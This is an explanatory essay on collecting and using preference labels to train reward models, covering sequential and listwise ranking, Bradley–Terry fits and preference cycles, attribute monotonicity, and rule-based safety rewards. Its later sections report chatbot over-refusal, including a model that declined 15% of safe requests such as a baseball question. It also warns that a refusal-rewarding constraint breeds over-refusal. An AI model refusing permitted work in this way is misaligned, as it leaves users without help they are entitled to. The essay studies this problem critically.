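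Answers rarely form a single chain. If the annotator prefers a to b and also c to b, nothing follows about a and c. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) calculated how many pairs each answer yields on average in SeqRank, their method for training robots from comparisons of short movement clips. The sequential version compares each new clip with the previous one, while root comparison compares it with the best clip so far. In root comparison, the m-th clip has a 1/m chance of being the best yet. If it is, the answer gives m − 1 pairs, because the new clip beats every earlier one. Otherwise, the answer gives only one pair. This averages 2(1 − 1/m) pairs per answer, which approaches two as m grows. The sequential version averages about 1.4, so five answers yield about seven pairs on average, not 15.

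With simulated labels, root comparison raised the average reward by 29% in movement tasks and the success rate by 25% in object-handling tasks, compared with independent pairs. The sequential version raised them by 10% and 1%. Hwang and colleagues also ran a study with 35 people, five of whom trained a running robot from scratch with 200 answers. Root comparison did 48% better than independent pairs on that task, though five people is a small sample. Participants found root comparison less tiring, rated it 3.9 out of 5 for satisfaction against 2.2 for independent pairs, and said that judging new clips against a favourite was convenient.

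A complete ranking yields more pairs. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced LiRE, which inserts each new clip into a ranked list by binary search. The annotator compares the clip with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it finds its place. Ranking M clips takes about M log2 M answers. With 100 answers per list, LiRE ranked about 47 clips and obtained 11.3 pairs per answer, while SeqRank obtained 2.2 on the same tasks. (Annotators could call two clips equal, so the 47 clips formed only about nine levels.)

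LiRE with 200 answers did better than independent pairs with 1,000, but the ranked list is only part of the reason. Choi and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a beats b with probability r(a)/(r(a) + r(b)). This spreads out the rewards of the best clips. On a lever-pulling task with 500 answers, the robot succeeded 51% of the time with neither change, 58% with the list alone, 70% with the new formula alone and 96% with both. On a sweeping task, LiRE did slightly worse than the standard method. Almost all the labels were simulated. The one test with human labels covered a single task, and one of the researchers did the labeling.

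Counting pairs per answer exaggerates the saving. Five yes/no answers carry at most five bits of information, whether they become five training pairs or 15. The inferred pairs add no information, but they can help a model learn how far apart items are by showing that f loses to everything and e to almost everything. Ranked lists also cover fewer items. The 100 answers used to rank 47 clips could have covered 200 clips in independent pairs, and a reward model that has to score new replies may need that variety more than a full ranking. Each question in a list depends on earlier answers, so several annotators can't easily share the work.

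A developer can also ask people for a ranking directly. In two control tasks, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that a model learned as well from rankings of three options as from choices of the best among five. Ranking questions take more effort, however, and Hwang and colleagues object that people struggle to keep several clips in mind at once. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) also reports that earlier theoretical performance guarantees for ranking feedback did not improve with the richer feedback and could get worse.

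### What happens when a link is wrong

If each of the five answers in the chain is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time. When a link is wrong, a may still beat f, since swapping c and d leaves both ends in place, but the chain no longer proves it. Asking an annotator to compare a and f directly would be much more reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if each reply beats the next 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, the odds of a beating f are 3⁵ = 243 to 1, so the annotator would choose a 99.6% of the time.

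Logical closure is one way to use the chain. It treats each answer as a fact and adds everything that follows from it. Closure leaves no room for doubt, and a contradiction makes it useless. For example, if another annotator prefers f to a, closure implies that every reply in the chain beats every other.

A fitted model instead weighs all the answers together. If four annotators judge each link and three of them prefer the earlier reply, the fit places neighbouring replies 1.1 apart and predicts that a beats f 99.6% of the time. If four more annotators then compare a and f directly and split two against two, the gap between neighbours shrinks to about 0.18, a compromise between the 20 answers along the chain and the four direct ones. The model now predicts that each reply beats the next 54% of the time and that a beats f 71% of the time.

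*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) used this approach for simulated aircraft. It compared each new flight with several random earlier ones, then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the whole network of answers. SeqRank and LiRE combine the two approaches. They infer the extra pairs, then fit a model that gives them the same weight as real answers. This can magnify a mistake. Suppose the best clip in a list of 47 wrongly loses its first comparison, against the middle clip. The search then places it just below the middle even if every later answer is right, so one wrong answer produces more than twenty wrong training pairs. Even so, when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of labels at random, LiRE lost less performance than independent pairs did.

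### Do people's preferences form cycles?

Even without errors, preferences may form a cycle, for example when one person ignores small differences. Suppose that letters a, b and c are increasingly kind but also carry increasing legal risk, and that an annotator picks the kinder letter unless it is much riskier. The annotator prefers b to a and c to b, but prefers a to c because c is much riskier than a.

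Evidence from psychology suggests that the Bradley–Terry formula fails more readily than transitivity does. Shah and colleagues cite four experimental studies, published between 1959 and 1997, in which formulas of this type fitted people's choices poorly. In the most recent, Ballinger and a co-author rejected all the formulas they tested but concluded that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". These studies long predate chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about safety labels.

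Pooling people's preferences can create a cycle even when each person is consistent. In an example from Shah and colleagues, recast here with five annotators, two rank three replies A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations that mix the six possible rankings of three options in random proportions, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. That figure depends on treating all mixtures as equally likely. Real annotators who share a written policy probably agree more than these simulated populations do, but having more replies to compare gives more opportunities for a cycle.

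If one annotator's answers form a cycle, the stated standard may combine several qualities with no rule for weighing them, and a clearer instruction could help. If only the pooled answers form a cycle, each annotator has a usable ranking, and clearer instructions will help only if the annotators disagree because of a misunderstanding.

Chatbot datasets are poorly suited to finding cycles of either kind because a cycle takes at least three comparisons among the same three replies, and a typical reply appears in only one comparison. A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model is not enough evidence of a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part. Any cyclic part worsens the fit, but actual cycles appear only when it outweighs the linear part.

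Researchers can ask language models as many questions as they like, so more is known about cycles in the models' choices. These cycles matter when a language model replaces the human annotators. Across 20 models choosing among items from Quora, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models were less likely to produce cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Models that favoured an option because of its position were more prone to cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was still −0.60, but a second, rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may switch between several orderings, each consistent in itself. Its answers would then form cycles for the same reason that a group's do.

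### What a single score recovers when there is no single ranking

Training a Bradley–Terry model on cyclic preferences still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, these scores give the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the true choice probabilities. The closest approximation is the one with the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

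This weighting can decide which reply ranks first. If the five annotators above compare each pair equally often, the fit places B 0.27 above A, and A 0.27 above C. The order follows the overall win rates (a rule called the Borda count in voting theory), which are 60% for B, 50% for A and 40% for C. Yet three of the five annotators prefer A to B. If the developer collects ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of the other pairs, A moves to the top, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. Active selection asks about some pairs more than others, so without a single ranking it can change both the scores the model converges to and how quickly it converges.

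More labels don't fix this. In simulated comparisons of 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues increased the labels from 128 to about 131,000. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When it was false, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the scores kept getting closer to the best approximation.

The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if, for each request, the winning and losing replies are drawn independently. A reply's score is then the logarithm of how much more common it is among winners than among losers. The replies are clearly not independent when someone writes the preferred one by editing the rejected one. Safety datasets may well include such pairs, since deleting the threat from a letter is an easy way to make one. Dependent pairs can still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so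 their presence doesn't prove the model wrong, but it is a reason to check.

### Models that allow cycles

If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any single ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests HRC, a model that separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The test data contained three replies that beat each other in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three. A model that gives each reply a single score can get at most five of these six pairs right, or 83%. The models that allow cycles first learned that the fourth reply beat the others, which raised their accuracy to 75%, and then began to learn the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster than GPM, an earlier model that represents each reply by several numbers, and finished with higher accuracy. GPM missed the cycle when it had only two numbers per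 reply.

The cycle in that test was artificial because it came from judging each pair on a different quality, such as honesty for one and helpfulness for another. A safety team that asks about a single stated standard might see far fewer cycles, and would then be using scarce labels to estimate a cyclic part that is close to zero.

A model that drops the single ranking needs another assumption in its place, or each pair will need its own labels. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) assumes that the table of win probabilities is approximately low-rank, meaning a small number of hidden factors generate most of it. This assumption allows cycles and still gives a bound on the error.

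Choosing a reply also becomes harder, because every reply in a cycle loses to another. One answer from game theory is a Nash equilibrium, which here is a random mixture of replies that no single reply beats more than half the time. For the five annotators, the mixture is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. If A refuses the request and B grants it, two users who send the same request could get opposite answers by chance.

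## How can known good and bad attributes replace labels?

Even if the eight letter profiles have a single ranking, it could be any of 8! = 40,320. A developer who knows which attributes make a letter safer can rule out nearly all of these rankings before collecting any labels. To do this, the developer imposes attribute monotonicity, the constraint that an item's score never falls when a known good attribute increases and the others stay fixed. The constraint also applies to known bad attributes once the developer reverses their scale, which is why the letters have an attribute for "no threat" instead of "threat".

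The constraint also orders letters that differ in several attributes. Adding a lawful alternative takes 000 to 010, and removing the threat takes 010 to 110. Neither step can lower the score, so 110 can't score below 000. Two items form a dominance pair if one of them is at least as good on every listed attribute and better on at least one. Attribute monotonicity settles the dominance pairs and leaves all other pairs open. (Strictly, it only rules out the wrong order. To rule out ties as well, the developer has to require that the score rises.)

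Annotators will sometimes pick the dominated reply. *On Nonparametric Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints* (Kotłowski and Słowiński) studies the same problem for items that people sort into ordered grades. Because real data don't always respect the order, it requires only that the better item be at least as likely as the other to receive any given grade or higher. For comparisons, the natural counterpart is that the dominating reply wins at least half the time, so a single label the other way doesn't refute it.

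### How many pairs does dominance settle?

Suppose for now that soft wording always makes a letter safer. If letter a is at least as good as letter b on an attribute, then both letters have it, neither has it, or only a has it. These three possibilities for each of three attributes give 3³ = 27 combinations. Eight of these compare a profile with itself, so 19 of the 28 pairs of different profiles are dominance pairs.

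The other nine pairs involve a trade-off, so people have to judge them. In three of them, each letter has one good attribute (such as 100 against 010), and in another three, each letter lacks one (such as 110 against 101). In the last three, one letter has one good attribute and the other letter has the other two. For example, to judge 100 against 011, people must decide whether a blunt letter with no threat and no alternative is safer than a softly worded threat that also offers mediation.

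With d yes/no attributes, the same argument gives 3^d − 2^d dominance pairs out of 2^d(2^d − 1)/2.

| Attributes | Profiles | Pairs | Settled by dominance | Share settled | Left for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 19 | 68% | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 211 | 43% | 285 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% | 465,751 |

For long lists of attributes, the share of pairs they settle is about 2 × (3/4)^d, where d is the number of attributes, so each new attribute reduces the share by roughly a quarter. Finely graded attributes settle even fewer pairs. If they are independent and never tie, the share is 2 × (1/2)^d, which is 25% for three attributes. Real attributes are often correlated, which can make the share higher or lower. Soons and Feelders (2014) used six datasets in *Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints in Active Learning for Ordinal Classification*, and the share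 ranged from 81% for cars described by four attributes to 7% for medical records described by eight.

Dominance saves more labels than the share of pairs it settles suggests, because the remaining answers must fit a single ranking. Only 48 of the 40,320 rankings respect all 19 dominance pairs. Finding the right ranking among 40,320 takes at least 16 answers from an annotator who never errs, while finding it among 48 takes at least six. If the score is also a weighted sum with positive weights, only 12 rankings remain, and the minimum is four answers. The ranking then depends only on the order of the three weights (six possibilities) and on whether the largest weight exceeds the sum of the other two.

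When annotators do err, the number of labels saved depends on how obvious the better response in each pair is. Suppose the true weights are 2.2 for no threat, 1.1 for a lawful alternative and 0.2 for soft wording. Annotators then prefer 110 to 010 about 90% of the time, and the majority of three labels is right 97% of the time, so knowing the direction in advance saves very few labels. But they prefer 111 to 110 only 55% of the time, and it takes about 270 labels before the majority is right with 95% probability. The constraint therefore saves the most labels on attributes with small effects, but these are also the attributes whose direction a developer is most likely to get wrong.

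### Building the order into the model

The simplest method is to add dominance pairs to the training data as if annotators had labelled them. The developer needs only 12 of the 19 pairs, the ones that differ in a single attribute, because scores that order those correctly also order the other seven correctly. For ten attributes, 5,120 such pairs imply all 58,025. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) calls these artificial labels virtual comparisons and tests them in a model of one user's preferences. It also tests starting from the assumption that the score is a weighted sum, which helped early on but could make the model worse later if the assumption was wrong. Using the weighted sum at the beginning and virtual comparisons throughout worked best.

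This method encourages monotonicity but doesn't guarantee it. A network can fit every added pair and still rank two other items in the wrong order. The added pairs also compete with human labels for influence on the model. Since the item with the better attributes always wins in these pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening their score gaps. If a developer adds thousands of them to a few hundred human labels, the model may mostly learn the easy part of the task.

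A penalty on negative slopes avoids the second problem. For each checked item and each good attribute, the training loss gains a term

λ max(0, −slope)²,

where the slope is the change in score when the attribute increases, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. If the model scores 110 at 0.3 and 010 at 0.5, removing the threat has a slope of −0.2, and the penalty is 0.04λ. Once 110 catches up with 010, the penalty is zero and stops pushing the scores apart. Monotonicity is still only encouraged, though, because training checks the slope at a limited number of points, and enough labels in the other direction can outweigh the penalty.

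A monotone network builds the guarantee into its formula. With one hidden layer, its score for an item with attributes x₁, …, x_d is

s(x) = Σₖ vₖ g(bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ),

where g is an increasing function and all the weights vₖ and wₖⱼ are zero or positive. (The offsets bₖ can be negative.) The slope for attribute j is Σₖ vₖ g′(·) wₖⱼ, a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it can't be negative anywhere. The same holds with more layers. To keep a weight positive during training, the developer can write it as e^u and let training adjust u freely. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) trains several monotone networks together on pairwise comparisons.

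The choice of g limits which preferences the network can learn. A popular choice in neural networks is max(0, z), which is flat below zero and then rises in a straight line. With this g and non-negative weights, each good attribute adds at least as much to the score when the others are present as when they are absent, so the network can't learn that a lawful alternative matters less once the threat is gone. An S-shaped g, which levels off at both ends, allows a good attribute to add either more or less when others are present.

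Monotone networks give a weaker guarantee when the score also uses an embedding of the text. A developer can let the embedding enter with weights of any sign and constrain only the three listed attributes. The score then never falls when "no threat" goes from 0 to 1 and the embedding stays fixed. But deleting a threat from a letter also changes its embedding, which may lower the score by more than the attribute raises it. To guarantee the order for real letters, the score has to depend on the attributes alone, so it can't use anything else in the text.

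Gaussian processes, another option, were popular for learning preferences from small datasets before large neural networks. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a setting called the kernel determines how similar the scores of nearby items are. One can add artificial observations that the function's slope is positive at chosen points. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) combines these observations with comparisons. The paper describes the result as only approximately monotone and notes that such a flexible model may need more observations.

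Chin, Manzie and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Processes with Monotonicity Constraints for Preference Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, turned the encouragement into a guarantee. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a weighted sum to the comparisons, with positive weights on the attributes known to be good.
2. Fit a Gaussian process that starts from this weighted sum and corrects it wherever the labels call for it.
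3. Blend the two sets of scores, giving the weighted sum a share α and the Gaussian process the rest, with α just large enough to make every required slope positive everywhere.

Suppose the weighted sum has slope β for an attribute, and the correction lowers that slope by at most m. The blend is then monotone in that attribute when α > 1 − β/m. With β = 1 and m = 2.5, α must exceed 0.6. Setting α to 1 always works because it leaves only the weighted sum. The developer can leave attributes unconstrained if they are not known to be good or bad.

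Chin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated engineer who trades off two properties of a control system. In each of 1,000 runs, the models learned from 90 noisy comparisons and then predicted the preferred setting in all 3,240 pairs among 81 new settings. Dominance determines the answer for 1,944 of those pairs.

| Model | Accuracy on dominance pairs | Accuracy on open pairs | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
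| Weighted sum alone | 100% | 76.8% | 90.7% |
| Unconstrained Gaussian process | 98.4% | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Monotone blend | 100% | 85.9% | 94.4% |

The guarantee fixed the few dominance pairs that the unconstrained model got wrong, but it lowered accuracy by more than three points on the open pairs, which are the ones that need a model. The blend did better overall in only 212 of the 1,000 runs. One reason is that a violation in one corner of the space moves the scores everywhere towards the weighted sum. Chin and colleagues justify the constraint partly as a way to reduce the data needed, but their experiment used a fixed number of comparisons and doesn't show a reduction. They also set the kernel by hand. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* criticises a 2018 Gaussian process method for needing kernel settings in advance.

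### How many labels does the order save?

The clearest reduction in data comes from a method that encourages the order without enforcing it. In *Preference Elicitation via Theory Refinement*, Haddawy, Ha and colleagues (2003) wanted assumptions to "guide but not constrain" what a model learns about a user. They wrote the assumptions as rules, used the rules to set a neural network's starting weights, and then trained the network on the user's answers as usual. Training could weaken or overturn any rule that didn't fit the answers. They report that even weak and somewhat inaccurate assumptions significantly reduced the data needed.

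Geisler, Ha and Haddawy (2001) tested this approach on simulated travellers choosing flights in *Modeling User Preferences via Theory Refinement*. Each flight had a cost, a duration and possibly a layover. Three rules covered the dominance pairs, including one that a traveller prefers a cheaper flight if it is no longer and has no more layovers. With the rules, the network reached about 84% accuracy from 30 comparisons, 40% to 60% fewer than the 50 to 75 it needed without them. The experiment used three sets of weights with ten runs for each, and the simulated preferences followed the rules exactly.

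Geisler and colleagues then tested the method with rules that were partly wrong. They shuffled parts of a simulated traveller's ranking, then measured the share of flight pairs on which it disagreed with the closest ranking that fitted the rules. With disagreement on 19% of pairs, the network with rules still reached 85% accuracy from 30 comparisons. At 36% disagreement its accuracy fell to 76%, and at 50% the rules no longer gave any advantage. These results are encouraging, but random shuffling is a mild kind of error. A traveller who consistently prefers longer flights contradicts one rule on every relevant pair. Annotators who disagree with a developer about soft wording might do the same.

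The same study found a way to get many comparisons from few judgements. The simulated traveller sorted 14 flights into seven liked and seven disliked ones. Each liked flight is preferred to each disliked one, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 comparisons. Trained on these, the network reached 89% accuracy with the rules and 72% without them. With about the same number of random comparisons, the network with rules reached 94% but needed judgements on almost a hundred flights. The rules therefore seem to help most when the answers cover few items.

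Evidence from real people is consistent with this pattern. *Eliciting Utilities by Refining Theories of Monotonicity and Risk* (Restificar, Haddawy and colleagues, 2002) used answers from 27 seriously ill hospital patients to 24 questions each. Patients stated how many guaranteed years of life they would value as much as an even chance of two other lengths of life. The rules were that anyone prefers the gamble if both its outcomes are better than the certain one, and prefers the certain outcome if it is better than both. The network with these rules was significantly more accurate than the one without them in 22 of 23 tests at the 90% confidence level, and its lead grew as the number of training answers fell. However, the patients judged gambles rather than comparing items. The study also generated a hundred artificial comparisons from each answer, many of them presumably easy, so the accuracy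 figures may be too high for both networks.

### Spreading one label to many items

Active learning can make more use of the order by treating a label for one item as a label for everything above or below it. Soons and Feelders did this with grades for single items instead of pairwise comparisons. In the letter example, an annotator would judge whether a letter is acceptable to send. If 110 is unacceptable, so are 100, 010 and 000. If 100 is acceptable, so are 110, 101 and 111. These judgments also provide a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable letters, which pairwise comparisons can't.

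Soons and Feelders choose the next question by counting how many items each possible answer would settle, then picking the item whose less informative answer settles the most. Only 20 of the 256 ways to accept or reject eight profiles respect the order, but the order can still save few labels. If the annotator accepts exactly those letters that have at least two good attributes, none of the verdicts on the six profiles between 000 and 111 follows from the others, so the annotator has to judge all six and the order saves only two of the eight labels.

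In larger collections with few attributes, a much smaller share of the items needs labels. In simulations with two attributes and two grades, 12 labels on average were enough to settle 80% of 833 items, and 67 labels settled all of them. Choosing items at random, while still spreading the labels to comparable items, took 27 labels to settle 80% and 95 to settle all. Most of the labels therefore go to settling the last fifth of the items, where few comparable items remain.

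On real data, the saving in labels depends heavily on how many pairs are comparable. In a dataset of 306 surgery patients, where dominance orders 33% of pairs, 20 labels settled 80% of the training items, or about 163. In the medical records, where only 7% of pairs are comparable, settling about 410 items took 256 labels, a saving of less than 40%. Accuracy on new items is less sensitive to the choice of questions. After 20 labels on the medical records, a simple classifier reached 78% accuracy with chosen questions and 77% with random ones, compared with 79% when trained on every label. Both versions spread labels along the order, so these results don't isolate the benefit of spreading.

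Labels are harder to spread when there are more grades, because one item's label often rules out some grades for another item but leaves more than one possible. In simulations with seven grades, a classifier trained only on items with one possible grade left was right 18% of the time after five chosen labels and 28% after five random ones. When Soons and Feelders also trained on items for which they had ruled out at least half of the grades, accuracy with chosen labels rose to 38%.

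All of these figures assume that the annotator never contradicts the order. Before the experiment, Soons and Feelders changed any labels in the real datasets that did, including those of 53 of the 768 medical records. A safety team can't do this in advance, and spreading labels also spreads mistakes. If the annotator wrongly labels 110 unacceptable, three other profiles could be labeled unacceptable as a result.

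Combining several annotators' grades can also create a violation where none exists. In an example adapted from Kotłowski and Słowiński, annotators grade one letter unsafe 10% of the time, borderline 50% and safe 40%. They grade a worse letter unsafe 30% of the time, borderline 30% and safe 40%. The better letter is more likely to be graded at least borderline and equally likely to be graded safe, so the order holds. But if each letter is given its most common grade, the better one is borderline and the worse one is safe, which reverses the order. The median grade is borderline for both letters, so using it avoids the problem.

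### Adding attributes without fixing their direction

A developer can also give the model the attributes and let the labels determine whether each one is good or bad. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) did this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 160,800 training pairs. The paper added each reply's length, a toxicity score, a refusal indicator and a measure of similarity to the user's request to the reply's text. The weights on these features could be positive or negative, and the features could interact with the embedding.

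Pairwise accuracy rose by 7 to 11 percentage points for all ten models tested. The best model improved from 72% to 83%. Used alone, toxicity raised that model's accuracy to 78%, similarity to 77%, length to 75% and refusal to 74%. The gain from length is surprising because preferred and rejected replies both averaged around 950 characters, with preferred replies only 16 characters longer. This result would be worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

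Oprea and Bâra did not measure how many labels the features save, and their result doesn't show whether fixing the signs of the weights in advance would help. It probably wouldn't help much with 160,800 pairs, which are far more than enough to determine the signs of four weights. With few labels, the signs can be uncertain. For example, if an attribute makes a reply win 75% of the time, the majority of five labels gets its sign wrong about one time in ten.

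The four features also differ in how safe they are to constrain. Lower toxicity is usually better, so a developer could reasonably fix its direction. Refusal is better for harmful requests but worse for harmless ones, and HH-RLHF contains both. A constraint that always rewards refusal would train the model to over-refuse, declining requests it should answer under the policy.

### What has to be true of the attributes

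An order built from attributes is reliable only if the developer measures them correctly, knows which direction of each is better, and leaves out nothing that would reverse the judgement. Mistakes matter more when the model guarantees the order. Contrary answers could override a rule in the flight experiment, but a monotone network can never learn to prefer a dominated item. Even if every annotator prefers 000 to 001, the network can at best give both the same score.

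Even an attribute as clear as a threat can be measured wrongly. Suppose a program detects threats by looking for violent words. It misses the threat in a letter that says "It would be a pity if something happened to your dog", so the developer records the letter as 110 instead of 010. The constraint then requires this letter to score at least as high as every letter recorded as 010, including letters that only threaten a noise complaint.

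The damage from the program's errors depends on how the pairs are formed. If half of all letters contain threats, and the program misses 20% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless letters, then about 17% of letters marked threat-free contain a threat. When a random letter marked threatening is paired with a random letter marked threat-free, both markings are correct 78% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. In the other 21% of pairs, both letters are threatening or both are harmless, so the constraint has no basis. Best-of-n selection makes this worse, because a larger pool is more likely to include a veiled threat that the program misses.

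Soft wording may be good or bad, because it can disguise a threat and keep the recipient from seeking help. If that harm outweighs the kinder tone, a constraint that treats soft wording as good wrongly ranks 001 above 000 and 011 above 010, and its ranking of 011 above 000 is unjustified. Leaving soft wording unconstrained is safer, but dominance then settles only 10 of the 28 pairs instead of 19. More detailed knowledge can make up for this. If the developer is sure that soft wording helps without a threat and hurts with one, and that removing a threat helps whatever the wording, these rules settle 22 pairs. Groups of annotators can also disagree about whether an attribute is good, in which case no single rule is right for everyone.

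An incomplete list can make the order wrong even if every listed attribute is correct. A letter could contain no threat, suggest mediation and be politely worded, but include a forged court order telling the neighbour to leave. Its profile is 111, so the constraint places it at or above every other letter, although most annotators would surely prefer an honest, blunt letter with profile 110. A longer list makes the order more reliable but leaves more pairs for people to judge. Adding "contains no forgery" as a fourth attribute fixes this error, for example, but reduces the share of pairs settled by dominance from 68% to 54%.

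A developer can test for all three problems by having annotators label a few dominance pairs before imposing the order. If annotators choose the dominating letter in 30 out of 30 random pairs, the true rate of reversals is below 10% with about 95% confidence. The sample should also include letters picked by best-of-n selection, because forged court orders may be very rare among ordinary letters but common among the highest-scoring ones.

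## How do written safety rules and severity levels supply an order?

A written safety policy can rank whole replies separately for harmful and harmless requests, because whether refusing is better than answering depends on the request. Developers have to write such a policy anyway to instruct annotators, who normally apply it to thousands of replies to produce labels for training a reward model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most of this labelling at OpenAI by having a language model apply the policy during training.

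### From a policy to tiers

In the example policy, each request calls for one of three types of response. Requests for criminal advice call for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. Requests for methods of self-harm call for a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's emotional state. Other requests call for compliance, even if they touch on harmful material, as when a user asks the chatbot to classify a hateful text.

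For each type, rules sort the possible replies into tiers. A simplified version for two of the types looks like this:

| Tier | The policy calls for a hard refusal | The policy calls for compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | Declines without judging the user | Answers completely |
| Less good | Declines but judges the user | Answers incompletely |
| Unacceptable | Does what the user asked | Declines |

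The rules combine propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acts as the grader, reading the request and the reply and estimating the probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues used narrow propositions because they had observed that language models judge these more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy. The full system had 21 propositions and five tiers.

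Under attribute monotonicity, an attribute always counts in the same direction, whereas tiers let the same proposition count for a reply under one response type and against it under another. Tiers only work if the developer sorts each request into the correct response type. In the experiments with rules, a program sorted the requests, and its labels matched human labels on about 88% of them. When the program misclassifies a harmless request as harmful, the order is reversed and a refusal is placed in the top tier.

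### Turning tiers into a reward

Training needs a number for each reply. Mu and colleagues started from a reward model r trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and added a weighted sum of the grader's probabilities φ:

R(reply) = r(reply) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(reply).

The sum also includes the probability that the reply belongs to each tier. To fit the weights, they had a language model write four replies of known quality to each request. For a request that calls for refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with disallowed content. If the two flawed refusals tie, the tiers order five of the six pairs. The roughly 5,900 training requests therefore give nearly 30,000 ordered pairs without anyone comparing two replies.

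For a pair in which reply a belongs to a higher tier than reply b, the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)).

Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter, which reply a politely declines to write and reply b writes. The helpfulness model scores a at 1 and b at 2.5, because b does what the user asked. To keep the example short, let there be only two propositions: "declines", with weight 1.5, and "contains disallowed content", with weight −2. The grader gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0 for reply a, and 0.1 and 0.9 for reply b. The total rewards are then

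R(a) = 1 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.35,

R(b) = 2.5 + 1.5 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.85.

The loss is max(0, 1 + 0.85 − 2.35) = 0, so this pair no longer affects the weights. If both weights were zero, the loss would be 2.5. If they were half as large as in the example, the two replies would tie at 1.675 and the loss would be 1.

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would keep widening the gap. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the aim is to enforce the safety order without changing the reward more than necessary, so that the original reward model still influences qualities like writing style.

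Fitting only about 20 weights takes few examples. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 requests per response type, with four synthetic replies each, were enough for a low error rate.

### How many human labels did the rules replace?

The researchers still had to check the grader. They marked the propositions as true or false for 518 synthetic replies, then revised the grader's instructions by hand until its answers matched theirs well. This took about 7,600 true-or-false judgements if they marked only the propositions relevant to each response type. For the comparison model, annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months rated about 27,000 replies, four for each of about 6,700 requests, on a scale from 1 to 7.

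Members of the research team then judged replies from three models without knowing which model wrote each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table.

| Safety training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

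The model trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content but refused 15% of the requests it should have answered. For instance, it declined to help when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

The ranking by F1 depends on weighting both kinds of error equally. That weighting places even the model with no safety training above the one trained on human ratings. A developer who considers one harmful reply worse than several needless refusals might rank them differently. Only 70 of the test prompts called for a hard refusal, so the differences in safety reflect a few replies. A larger test on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, shows more clearly that the model trained with rules was less safe than the one trained on human ratings. Depending on which program judged the replies, the first gave unsafe replies 4% to 5%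 of the time and the second 0.2% to 1.2%.

To compare the methods with the same number of human-labelled replies, Mu and colleagues cut the human ratings to 518 and trained a smaller model. It reached an F1 of 81.5 on an automated test, compared with 85.7 for the model trained on all the human ratings and 94.1 for the model trained with rules. A model with no safety training scored 89.9, so by this measure training on 518 ratings made the model worse. Mu and colleagues suspect that the model could not learn where to start refusing from so few ratings. They call the comparison a ballpark estimate because different people labelled the two datasets. Even with the same number of labelled replies, the model trained with rules had more information, because it also drew on the written policy, thousands of synthetic replies and a grader about the size of GPT-4.

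Most of the benefit seems to come from the order of the tiers rather than the fitted weights. Mu and colleagues also tried evenly spaced weights set by hand, from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for disallowed content. These gave an F1 of 93.1, only a point lower than with the fitted weights, though with more over-refusal.

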